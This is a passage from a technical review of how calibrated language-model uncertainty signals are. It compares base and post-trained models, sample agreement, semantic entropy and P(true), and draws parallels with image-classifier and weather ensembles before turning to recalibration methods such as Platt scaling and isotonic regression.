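The assumption here is that pretraining has already found any simple change to the network that would lower its loss. An earlier theorem supports part of this by showing that minimising loss over slightly larger networks removes the gains that small networks can represent. The assumption also has to hold on each set of test questions separately, not just on the training text as a whole.

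**The gain is easy if the model can foresee its own answers (partly proved).** A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't adjust a whole answer at once. Let g be the chance that the answer will end up in the most common group, given the text so far. To make the adjustment, the model has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

1 + (f − 1)g,

where g includes that token, and then rescale. Here f is the factor that changes the odds from 0.7/0.3 to 0.6/0.4, which is 0.643. If the most common answer is "Paris", opening with "It's" or "The capital is" leaves g at about 0.7, so these openings all get the same factor and nothing changes yet. The adjustment happens where the answers part, because "Paris" gets a factor of 0.643 and "Rome" a factor of 1.

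Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this if it has access to g, and they conjecture that a network will learn to do it whenever g is easy to predict. Predicting g requires estimating, before the first word, how often the model will give each answer, but it doesn't require identifying the right one.

If the whole argument holds, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. The argument gives no reason to expect calibration after training with a different loss, or when the model can't predict its answer before reasoning through the problem.

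### Base models that answer directly

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), with up to 10,000 questions from each. Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of reasoning. They drew the 50 samples at temperature 1 and measured calibration with SmoothECE. They fixed its smoothing width at 0.05, which makes the results easier to compare with ordinary binned results.

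Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration didn't improve with size or accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its samples also agree less with each other.

The number of samples matters for a test like this, because chance inflates the share of the most common answer, especially in small samples. If a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, the leading answer's share averages 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in fifty. With ten samples, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident on its hardest questions. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its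 share. This makes the confidence slightly too low, because the first half sometimes picks an answer that isn't the most probable one.

### What post-training does

Developers almost always train a base model further before releasing it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, usually with the same log-loss as in pretraining. Other methods reward answers that people prefer or that pass a check, and these rewards are not proper scoring rules.

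A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and that the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives A in a share s of its samples, the expected reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s,

which is highest at s = 1. The samples then agree completely, and the stated risk is 0 when the true risk is 0.4. The penalty |r − E| had the same fault, since it is lowest at an extreme.

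Nakkiran and colleagues found many of the post-trained models miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. Their cleanest comparison uses three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. The third was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory well, because DPO is the only one of the three stages that doesn't use a proper loss, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

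*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for correct mathematics answers raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence also varied much less from one problem to the next, with the variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

The pattern has been known for some time in multiple-choice tests, where a model's confidence is simply the probability of an option letter. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented a higher ECE after instruction tuning in 2023, as Müller and colleagues recount. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

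| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Error rate, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The tuned models had an average ECE of 0.22 in the chat format that users normally see and 0.19 without it. The base models averaged 0.06, so most of the increase came from the tuning itself. All six models became more accurate after tuning. The ECE of the tuned Gemma models is close to their error rate, which is the ECE a model would have if it gave every answer 100% confidence.

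Supervised fine-tuning may harm calibration, despite what the Mistral comparison suggests. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo2, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of its post-training, and found that every kind of post-training made calibration worse on TriviaQA. However, they measured the average probability of the tokens in an answer, which also depends on wording, so a model that settled on one phrasing would look more confident even if it were no surer of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues have also broadened their description of the main result. Their 2025 abstract attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, while the abstract of the 2026 conference version refers to instruction-tuning procedures in general.

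*BaseCal* also tests whether the base model can provide calibrated probabilities for a tuned model's answers. The tuned model writes the answer, and the base model then assigns probabilities to the answer's tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this lowered the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.17 to 0.03 without any labels. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, the ECE fell only from 0.45 to 0.25. A base model's probabilities are evidently not a reliable risk score for every set of questions, at least when the answers came from another model.

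Agreement among sampled answers looks much less well calibrated in commercial models than in base models. Wang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models, and the ECE ranged from 0.18 to 0.69 across three sets of questions. On SimpleQA, which Nakkiran and colleagues also used, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer had an average share of 0.835, but only 48 percent of those answers were right. That difference accounts for the entire ECE of 0.35, so the confidence must have been too high in practically every bin. Measuring the share on separate samples lowered the ECE by at most 0.02, so very little of the error comes from choosing the most common answer and measuring its share on the same samples.

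Ding found something similar for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, with average agreement of 0.89, accuracy of 0.48 and an ECE of 0.41. Using agreement as the probability gave a Brier score of 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 from predicting the base rate every time. Neither study could test the base versions of these models, so neither can show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training. But they do show that the calibration of base models doesn't carry over to the products people use.

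### What reasoning does

Even base models lost their calibration when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. They became underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems, although they were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Scattered calculation errors would explain this.

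The theory predicts that calibration will fail, but not whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident. When a problem takes several steps of arithmetic, the model can't predict before the first step how its final answers will be distributed, so it can't make the adjustment that would calibrate them. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. But Müller and colleagues found that agreement on the final answer was well calibrated after post-trained models reasoned at length.

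### A probe that needs no labels

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly. They added a LoRA adapter, a small trainable add-on, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter on the model's own 50 samples per GSM8K question, right or wrong. The goal was to read a question and immediately produce the original model's final answers in the same proportions.

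The test is how far the adapter falls short on 2,000 new questions. Its log-loss can't be lower on average than the semantic entropy of the original model's answers, so the gap

log-loss of the adapter − semantic entropy of the model

measures how hard the answers are to foresee. With three styles of response, this gave 15 combinations. Those with a small gap were well calibrated. The ones with a large gap and a large calibration error were the cases with written reasoning, plus the smallest model answering in full sentences.

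This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it covers only one family of models and one set of problems. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, and other differences between the two might also explain it. The probe can be informative only about models trained with a proper loss. If a post-trained model gives the same answer every time it is sampled on a problem, its answers are very easy to predict, so its gap could be close to 0 even if half of them are wrong.

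### When disagreement equals error

A related result for image classifiers may make it possible to estimate the error rate on new images without labeling them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks that differed only in random details, such as their starting weights or the order of the training images, and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. This disagreement rate was close to the error rate, though it could have been anywhere from 0, if both networks made the same mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same image.

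On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, networks with different starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. When the networks were also trained on separate images, their average error rate was 33.6% and they disagreed on 34.8% of the images.

Jiang and colleagues derive the equality from calibration. Their ensemble consists of every network that the training procedure could produce, and q_k is the share of these networks that assign an image to class k. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated if, for every class k and every value q, a fraction q of the images with q_k = q belong to class k.

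With two classes, A and B, take all the images that a share q of the networks label A. Two networks drawn at random disagree if the first says A and the second B, or the reverse:

disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If the ensemble is calibrated, a fraction q of these images are really A, and a random network gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are really B, and it gets those wrong with probability q:

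error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

At each q, the true labels have the same distribution as the labels from another random network, so a network disagrees with the true label as often as it disagrees with another network. For q = 0.8, both rates are 0.32. Because the two rates are equal at every q, they are also equal over the whole data set.

The same argument holds with more classes. Disagreement is 1 − Σ E[q_k²], and error is 1 − Σ E[q_k·1(Y = k)], where 1(Y = k) is 1 if the image belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. Class-wise calibration makes the two sums equal term by term. Error here means the error of a single random network. A majority vote at q = 0.8 would be wrong only 20 percent of the time.

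Samples from a language model can replace the networks if the delivered answer is drawn in the same way as the others. The average of d is then the disagreement rate. In the invented data this average is 0.20, so the equality would predict 200 errors among the 1,000 answers, but there were 260. Even a correct prediction wouldn't show that d is calibrated, because the total would also match if 20 percent of the answers were wrong at every value of d, in which case d would carry no information about errors.

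### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022) reply in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. Disagreement equals error if the ensemble is calibrated on the images in question, but checking the calibration requires labels, and those labels are enough to measure the error directly.

They point out that the disagreement rate is really the model's predicted error, meaning the error it would have if its own probabilities were true. Their example has two classes. The true chance of A is 0.7, but the model gives A a probability of 0.2. If the model draws its label from its own probabilities, then

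error = 1 − (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.62

disagreement = 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32.

The actual error is almost twice the disagreement. If the true chance of A had been 0.2, the error would have equalled the disagreement of 0.32, but the model's labels would have been the same, so we cannot distinguish the two cases using unlabelled data.

After reading a draft of the critique, Jiang and colleagues accepted the point in their published version, but suggested that calibration may be safe to assume when the new images resemble the training images. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration error grew as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even among ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The error was larger on CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source. Error that grows with disagreement is a serious problem for a risk score,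 which is supposed to flag the cases with high disagreement.

Their results don't undermine the original observation, though. The overall error rate still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between the two levelled off. Kirsch and Gal accept this as a real regularity that the calibration theory doesn't explain. Jiang and colleagues had also found that the equality roughly held for many changes of image style, such as from photographs to paintings, but not all. With pretrained networks, it failed from photographs to cartoons and between photographs and sketches in either direction.

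### What "untrained" means in these cases

The answer shares of a base model and the votes of an image ensemble are called untrained because nobody fitted them to records of the system's errors. But the underlying models had already learned from many correct answers, the image networks by training on labelled pictures and the base models by minimising log-loss on text that mostly gives correct answers to questions like those in the tests. Only the last step, which turns the samples or votes into a number, is untrained. If that number is calibrated, it is because the earlier training fitted the probabilities it reflects.

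That training has to be the right kind and stop at the right time. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why calibration varies so much among image classifiers but not among base language models. Language model developers watch the log-loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas classifier developers often care only about accuracy and keep training after the log-loss starts rising.

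The calibration is also relative to the training text, which can be wrong. If 70 percent of the text on some question repeats a popular myth, a model that matches the text will repeat the myth in about 70 percent of its samples. The risk score for that answer is then about 0.3, even though the answer is wrong. Such cases may balance out across all questions, but a test made up of them would show severe overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions.

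Finally, the samples have to follow the probabilities the model learned, which means drawing them at temperature 1. A lower temperature would make even a calibrated base model look overconfident, because likely answers would make up more of the samples without being right more often.

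## What tests on weather ensembles and language models found

Weather services have used an untrained signal as a probability since the early 1990s. They run a forecasting model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and these runs are the members of an ensemble. If 15 of 50 members produce rain, the simplest forecast is a 30 percent chance of rain. Nobody fits this share to past rainfall, so it is untrained, like the share of disagreeing samples from a language model.

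Such shares are informative, but their scale needs correcting. The long flat stretch in the reliability diagram for Niamey shows how far off an uncorrected share can be. *Evaluation of Eta–RSM Ensemble Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts* (1998), by Thomas Hamill and Stephen Colucci, tested a 15-member American ensemble on 13 days between September 1995 and January 1996. After adjustment for faults in earlier forecasts, the ensemble beat the established statistical forecasts for every category of precipitation except whether a measurable amount would fall.

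The usual fault is that the ensemble members are too alike. Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues studied this in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005), using two-day forecasts of temperature and air pressure from a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. If the real weather behaved like a sixth member, the observed temperature would be equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it would be colder or warmer than all five forecasts a third of the time. When the members are too alike, this happens more often. The researchers replaced the raw members with a bell curve whose centre and width they fitted to past forecasts, which was much better calibrated.

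When an ensemble has too little spread, the curve on its reliability diagram is too flat, like the one for d. Suppose the members' temperatures follow a bell curve around the ensemble average with a standard deviation of 1 degree, while the real temperature follows a bell curve around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. When the average is 1 degree above freezing, 16 percent of the members forecast frost, but frost occurs 31 percent of the time. When the average is 1 degree below freezing, 84 percent forecast frost, but it occurs 69 percent of the time.

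Varying a weather ensemble's starting conditions accounts for only some of the possible forecast errors, because the members usually share a model and its simplifications. If the model handles thunderstorms badly, all the members can miss the same storm, just as a language model can repeat a false belief in every sample.

An AI ensemble can instead learn the right spread from past weather. Simon Lang and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained one, which they describe in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), on a loss based on the continuous ranked probability score:

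CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1(y ≤ t))² dt,

where F(t) is the share of members that forecast a value of at most t, y is the value that occurred, and 1(y ≤ t) is 1 if y was at most t and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the forecast "at most t", added up over every threshold t. The training therefore penalises wrong shares directly, with a correction for the small number of members. The AI ensemble beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and forecast ranges. That is a result about overall accuracy and not calibration alone, but it comes from a system whose shares have been fitted to outcomes, which the shares in the older ensembles were not.

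### Useful rankings with unusable probabilities

Raw signals from language models can be much further off than those from weather ensembles. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, evaluated 21 uncertainty measures on factual questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). For semantic entropy on TriviaQA, their four small open models gave these results when they answered without written reasoning:

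| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 0.699 | 0.662 | 0.591 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.753 | 0.512 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.769 | 0.453 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.814 | 0.306 | 0.281 |

Semantic entropy's rankings are about as good as d's in the invented data, or better. But every Brier score is above 0.25, and so worse than the score for stating a risk of 0.5 for every answer. Semantic entropy would therefore help a user here decide which answers to check first, but anyone reading it as a probability would do better to ignore it.

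Part of the variation in ECE comes from the models' accuracy. Overconfidence can produce an ECE of 0.66 only if at least 66 percent of the answers are wrong. If two models give equally confident answers, the more accurate one will have the lower ECE, so the larger model's lower ECE in each family doesn't show that its samples are a better guide to its errors.

On the mathematics problems, even the ranking was poor. The AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.46 and 0.60 for the four models, and its ECE was between 0.57 and 0.92. The models had to state the result without working it out first. Nearly all their answers were wrong, including those repeated across samples, so agreement between samples was of little use.

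Srey and colleagues found similar mismatches in a wider range of signals. They tested ten scores on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, science questions (SciQ) and questions about obscure people and things (PopQA). Four come from the model's token outputs, and others from its internal states or from repeated samples. Two are self-assessments and so not passive signals: a confidence level that the model outputs in words, and P(true), the probability it assigns to "True" when prompted to judge whether its own answer is true.

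For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.738 and an ECE of 0.637. On SciQ the figures were 0.701 and 0.560. Unlike this probability, several of the other scores are not confined to the range 0 to 1, and Srey and colleagues do not explain how they rescaled them, beyond taking confidence as the inverse of uncertainty. The raw ECEs for entropies and similar scores therefore depend on an unstated conversion as well as on the signal.

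Seifi and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting raw calibration only for scores that come with a probability scale. In their tests of twelve multimodal models, which answer questions about images, only the two self-assessments had such a scale. The raw ECE was 0.25 for P(true) and 0.29 for stated confidence. Stated confidence did badly partly because the models rarely expressed doubt, giving the highest possible confidence in 81 percent of the replies that a program could read.

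### Rankings that fail

Srey and colleagues call it "proxy failure" when a signal stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The clearest examples are on PopQA, where 13 of the 50 combinations of model and score had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning wrong answers tended to look safer than right ones. The same score could work well for one model and rank answers backwards for another. The probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.874 for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model and 0.330 for Qwen3. CoE-R, a score that tracks how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer, reached 0.738 for Qwen3 but 0.185 for Gemma 2.

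Errors could sometimes still be detected in these cases. For Qwen3 on PopQA, P(true) had an AUROC of 0.839, even though five of the other scores had AUROCs below 0.37. But a user with no labelled answers cannot tell from the scores alone which ones have reversed.

To explain proxy failure, Srey and colleagues prove that a signal with little information about errors must rank them almost at random. If p is the share of right answers,

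|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I(E; U) / (2p(1 − p)) ),

where I(E; U) is the mutual information between error and signal, in nats. The proof has two steps. First, the distance of the AUROC from one half is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that right and wrong answers give to any set of signal values. Second, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that distance in terms of the mutual information.

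In the invented data, the AUROC is 0.247 above one half, the total variation distance is 0.416, and the right-hand side of the bound is 0.466. The bound holds, but it would have allowed an AUROC of up to 0.97. It is useful mainly for signals that carry almost no information, because guaranteeing an AUROC below 0.55 at the same base rate would require mutual information under 0.001 nats, compared with 0.083 for d.

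The bound also can't explain the most striking failures on PopQA. It limits how far the AUROC can be from one half in either direction, so a signal with an AUROC of 0.185 must contain a good deal of information about errors. The mistake is assuming that higher values mean more risk. An AUROC near one half also doesn't prove that the information is missing, since errors could be concentrated in the middle of the signal's range.

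A second theorem concerns token entropy. Srey and colleagues imagine a model that has one right and one wrong response to each question and chooses between them with equal probability. The two responses are identical until one token, where they differ, and after that each has only one possible continuation. Whichever response the model gives, the entropy is log 2 at that token and 0 at every other, so it can't distinguish right from wrong. The construction can include a real model's behaviour as one component, but the entropy remains uninformative only if that component has a small weight. The theorem proves that entropy can fail completely, but doesn't establish how often it does.

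Some of the observed failures may come from the implementation. Semantic entropy has worked in many other studies, but its AUROC on SciQ was below 0.5 for all five models that Srey and colleagues tested. On TriviaQA, they report 0.498 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.521 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Ou and colleagues got 0.753 and 0.814 on the same question set with models of the same families and sizes. The two studies may have used different prompts, sampling settings, tests for equal meaning and ways of marking answers. The differences in AUROC, 0.255 and 0.293, are too large to treat either study's figures as a property of semantic entropy itself.

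Seifi and colleagues trace some differences to particular settings. Their models gave short answers at a temperature of 0.1, and the highest token entropy in those answers predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.62. When the models answered the same questions again at temperature 1, the entropy of the second pass predicted errors in the first answers with an AUROC of 0.75. Changing the temperature can therefore worsen how well entropy ranks answers by risk, as well as distort the scale of the scores.

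Their procedure suggests how, because they computed entropy after applying the temperature and filtering out unlikely tokens. The filter kept only the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.9. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes these to 0.983 and 0.017. The filter then removes the second token, and the entropy is exactly 0. A nearly certain model also gets 0, so entropy can't distinguish the two cases. At temperature 1, both tokens survive and the entropy is 0.67.

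The length of the answer also matters. One of the image benchmarks, MM-Vet, appeared twice in their study, with the same 218 questions but with instructions to answer briefly or in detail. Accuracy hardly changed (55.4 and 54.6 percent), but the AUROCs did:

| Score | Brief answers | Detailed answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.71 | 0.72 |
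| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Kernel language entropy resembles semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity between samples instead of sorting them into groups. The highest token entropy may lose so much on long answers because they contain many tokens where the model could choose between harmless wordings. P(true) improves, perhaps because a full answer gives the model more to judge. Multiple-choice questions cause the opposite problem for semantic entropy. On ScienceQA, ten samples fell into an average of only 1.4 groups, so many questions must have received the same score of 0.

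### What a fitted map changed

If a raw score has a good AUROC but a high ECE, its scale may be the only problem. Srey and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on labelled answers to convert each score into a probability. For Qwen3 on TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE of the answer probability from 0.637 to 0.055, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.738 to 0.736. Almost all of the measured miscalibration was therefore in the scale. For Ministral, the average ECE across all ten scores fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, from 0.33 to 0.06 on SciQ and from 0.35 to 0.14 on PopQA.

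The results on PopQA were less uniform, as these cases show:

| Model and score | ECE, raw | ECE, mapped | AUROC, raw | AUROC, mapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 (4B), answer probability | 0.802 | 0.061 | 0.330 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), CoE-R | 0.444 | 0.060 | 0.185 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3 (4B), semantic entropy | 0.802 | 0.042 | 0.368 | 0.422 |
| Ministral 3 (8B), energy | 0.188 | 0.284 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
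| Llama 3.2 (3B), stated confidence | 0.082 | 0.301 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

Unlike a strictly increasing map, this network could reorder the scores, as the first two rows show. Reversing the order of a score with an AUROC of 0.185 gives exactly 0.815, the value for Gemma 2 after mapping. Reversing the answer probability from Qwen3 would give 0.670, which accounts for most of the increase to 0.691. These improvements came from the labels, from which the network learned which end of the scale meant higher risk, so they are not evidence that the raw scores ranked errors well.

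The low ECEs in the table can be misleading. After mapping, semantic entropy had an ECE of only 0.042, yet it ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones slightly more often than not. A network that had learned little more than the base rate could produce this result.

In the last two rows, mapping made calibration worse. This happened in 8 of the 150 combinations of model, score and question set. Calibration error rose most for the stated confidence of Llama 3.2, which had been well calibrated and extremely good at ranking. The training method may be responsible. Besides log-loss, the network minimised a penalty for ranking errors, which is not a proper scoring rule, and Srey and colleagues used the AUROC on held-out answers to decide when to stop training. The AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it can't detect worsening calibration.

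Seifi and colleagues used a simpler map based on the error rates in eight bins, and the mapped scores still had a considerable ECE. For each model and score, they fitted one map to a mixture of answers from all their benchmarks and then applied it to each benchmark. The averages were:

| Score | AUROC | ECE, mapped | Brier, mapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 0.74 | 0.109 | 0.192 |
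| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.71 | 0.118 | 0.204 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.109 | 0.211 |
| P(true) | 0.71 | 0.131 | 0.213 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.114 | 0.215 |
| The same risk for every answer | 0.50 | 0.110 | 0.233 |

None of the scores has a clearly lower ECE than a constant, because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. Average accuracy was 85 percent on ScienceQA but 46 percent on MMMU, a set of harder questions from many subjects. Across the six sets of questions, accuracy differed from the overall average of 61 percent by an average of 10.5 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the constant's ECE. Neither a signal that lacks a base rate nor a single map can correct for such differences.

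On average, the signals had better Brier scores than the constant, with skill scores relative to it of 0.18 for kernel language entropy and 0.12 for semantic entropy. But these averages include failures on particular kinds of answer. For sentence-length replies, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64, yet its mapped Brier score was 0.226, slightly worse than the constant's 0.223. Its ranking still contained information about errors, but the probabilities assigned to its scores were learned from a mixture of question types, which cancelled the benefit.

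### Agreement between reasoned answers

The untrained signal with the most favourable result is the share of sampled answers that agree. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four scores on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. The responses came from twelve open models that had been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length, and that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The share of agreeing answers was the best calibrated of the four scores, and its reliability diagrams stayed close to the diagonal for both multiple-choice questions and calculations.

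The other three scores had little or no relationship to correctness in most cases. In several models, P(true) was close to 1 for nearly every answer. Stated confidence was concentrated on a few high values, although it was more informative in some reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss family on difficult questions. The last score, claim-conditioned probability, estimates how much of the probability for each token goes to alternatives that preserve the meaning, then multiplies these estimates. In a long response, the product shrinks towards 0 whether or not the answer is right. For example, 500 tokens at 0.99 each give a product of about 0.007.

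The total of 685,000 responses makes the evidence look larger than it is. Each model answered about 2,000 different questions, 250 from each of eight sets, and the rest of the responses are repetitions. Measuring agreement requires the repetitions, but ten responses to one question are not independent tests of calibration, so they do little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

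The format of the multiple-choice tests also limits the result. The models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, and agreement meant giving the same verdict on that option. A model that rejected every option would agree with itself completely and be right 75 percent of the time. The finding may not hold for the harder task of choosing one option from four. When Ding tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond in this more usual format, agreement was badly overconfident. Müller and colleagues also included GPQA questions, but they used different models as well as a different format, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

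Müller and colleagues sampled at only one temperature. They argue that trying others would add little, because temperature mainly changes how much the responses vary. That is a reasonable defence for three of their scores. But the share of agreeing answers measures variation between responses, so its good calibration might not hold at another temperature.

In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues examined the probabilities that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to the letters of multiple-choice options. These probabilities matched accuracy better on factual questions than on questions that required reasoning. Instruction tuning usually pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral had the same problem, while the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gave more intermediate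 probabilities and were better calibrated. The results varied by developer rather than by model size, so Müller and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training methods, which the developers have not fully disclosed.

ECE also ranked two diagrams from this experiment in the wrong order. It was lower, meaning better, for the one with no meaningful relationship between confidence and accuracy than for the one where accuracy clearly rose with confidence. When nearly every answer has the same high confidence, ECE mostly reflects overall accuracy.

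### How far the results agree

Across the studies, a raw signal can rank errors well and still be useless as a probability. This holds for weather ensembles, answer probabilities and semantic entropy, and for different measures of calibration. There is much less agreement about which signal is best. Ou and colleagues prefer two measures based on the similarity between samples, Müller and colleagues prefer the share of agreeing answers, and Seifi and colleagues choose a signal based on the length of the answer. P(true) has an AUROC of 0.71 in their study but no meaningful relationship to correctness in the science benchmark.

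Exact ECEs are a weak basis for settling these disagreements. On the programming problems, Ou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.500, an ECE of 0.170 and a Brier score of 0.250 for one token-probability score from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A constant risk of 0.5 would produce the same figures if 67 percent of the answers were right. Semantic entropy had an ECE of 0.391 and a Brier score of 0.375 on the same problems, so the constant would look like the better uncertainty signal on ECE alone.

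Some of their other calibration figures are inconsistent. The Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, because the average size of the errors can't exceed the square root of their average square. For one sample-based measure on the mathematics problems, the smaller Qwen3 model has an ECE of 0.426, so its Brier score should be at least 0.18, but the reported score is 0.029. The semantic entropy figures in the table above pass this check, but the comparison of methods by calibration deserves some caution.

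All four language-model studies rely mainly on open models, many of them small, and none includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that agreement among samples from five commercial models was poorly calibrated. Those models were far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so greater capability evidently hasn't been enough to make the raw share of agreeing samples a reliable probability.

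## Turning the signal into a probability with labelled cases

When a signal ranks errors well but gives the wrong probabilities, labelled cases can supply the missing scale. This is recalibration, and the procedure is short:

1. Take a random sample of the questions the system will face, record the signal for each answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Fit a map from the signal to the error rate on part of the sample.
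3. Test the map on the rest, comparing its Brier score or log-loss with those of the raw signal and the base rate.

The labelled cases have to resemble the cases where the map will be used. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, assume that both come from the same distribution. Published benchmarks are risky because a language model may have seen the questions in training. It would then answer them correctly more often than new questions, and the map would understate the risk on new ones.

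### Binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Histogram binning divides the signal's range into bins and gives each bin its own error rate. In the invented data, each value of d can be its own bin, so the values map to 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. Binning assumes nothing about the shape of the curve. It suits signals that have few values and many labelled cases at each value.

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

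r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bu))),

where u is the signal and r the stated risk. The fit chooses the a and b with the lowest log-loss on the labelled cases. Since u can be any number, an entropy needs no conversion to the 0 to 1 range first. Platt also softened the labels, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012) explain in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*. With W wrong and C right answers, the target for a wrong answer is (W + 1)/(W + 2) instead of 1, and for a right one it is 1/(C + 2) instead of 0. This stops a handful of labels from pushing the curve all the way to 0 or 1.

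Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never falls as the signal rises. It uses the same pooling steps as CORP, merging neighbouring groups until the rates no longer fall. For example, if five answers, in order of rising signal, are right, wrong, right, right and wrong, their error rates are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The second and third pool to 1/2, which is still above the fourth, so the second, third and fourth pool to 1/3. The map is then 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. The 0 and the 1 rest on one answer each, and a single new error at the low end would make the log-loss infinite.

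The invented error rates already rise with d, so isotonic regression pools nothing and gives the same map as binning. Platt scaling does less well:

| Map | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.8 | Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (raw d) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.1720 |
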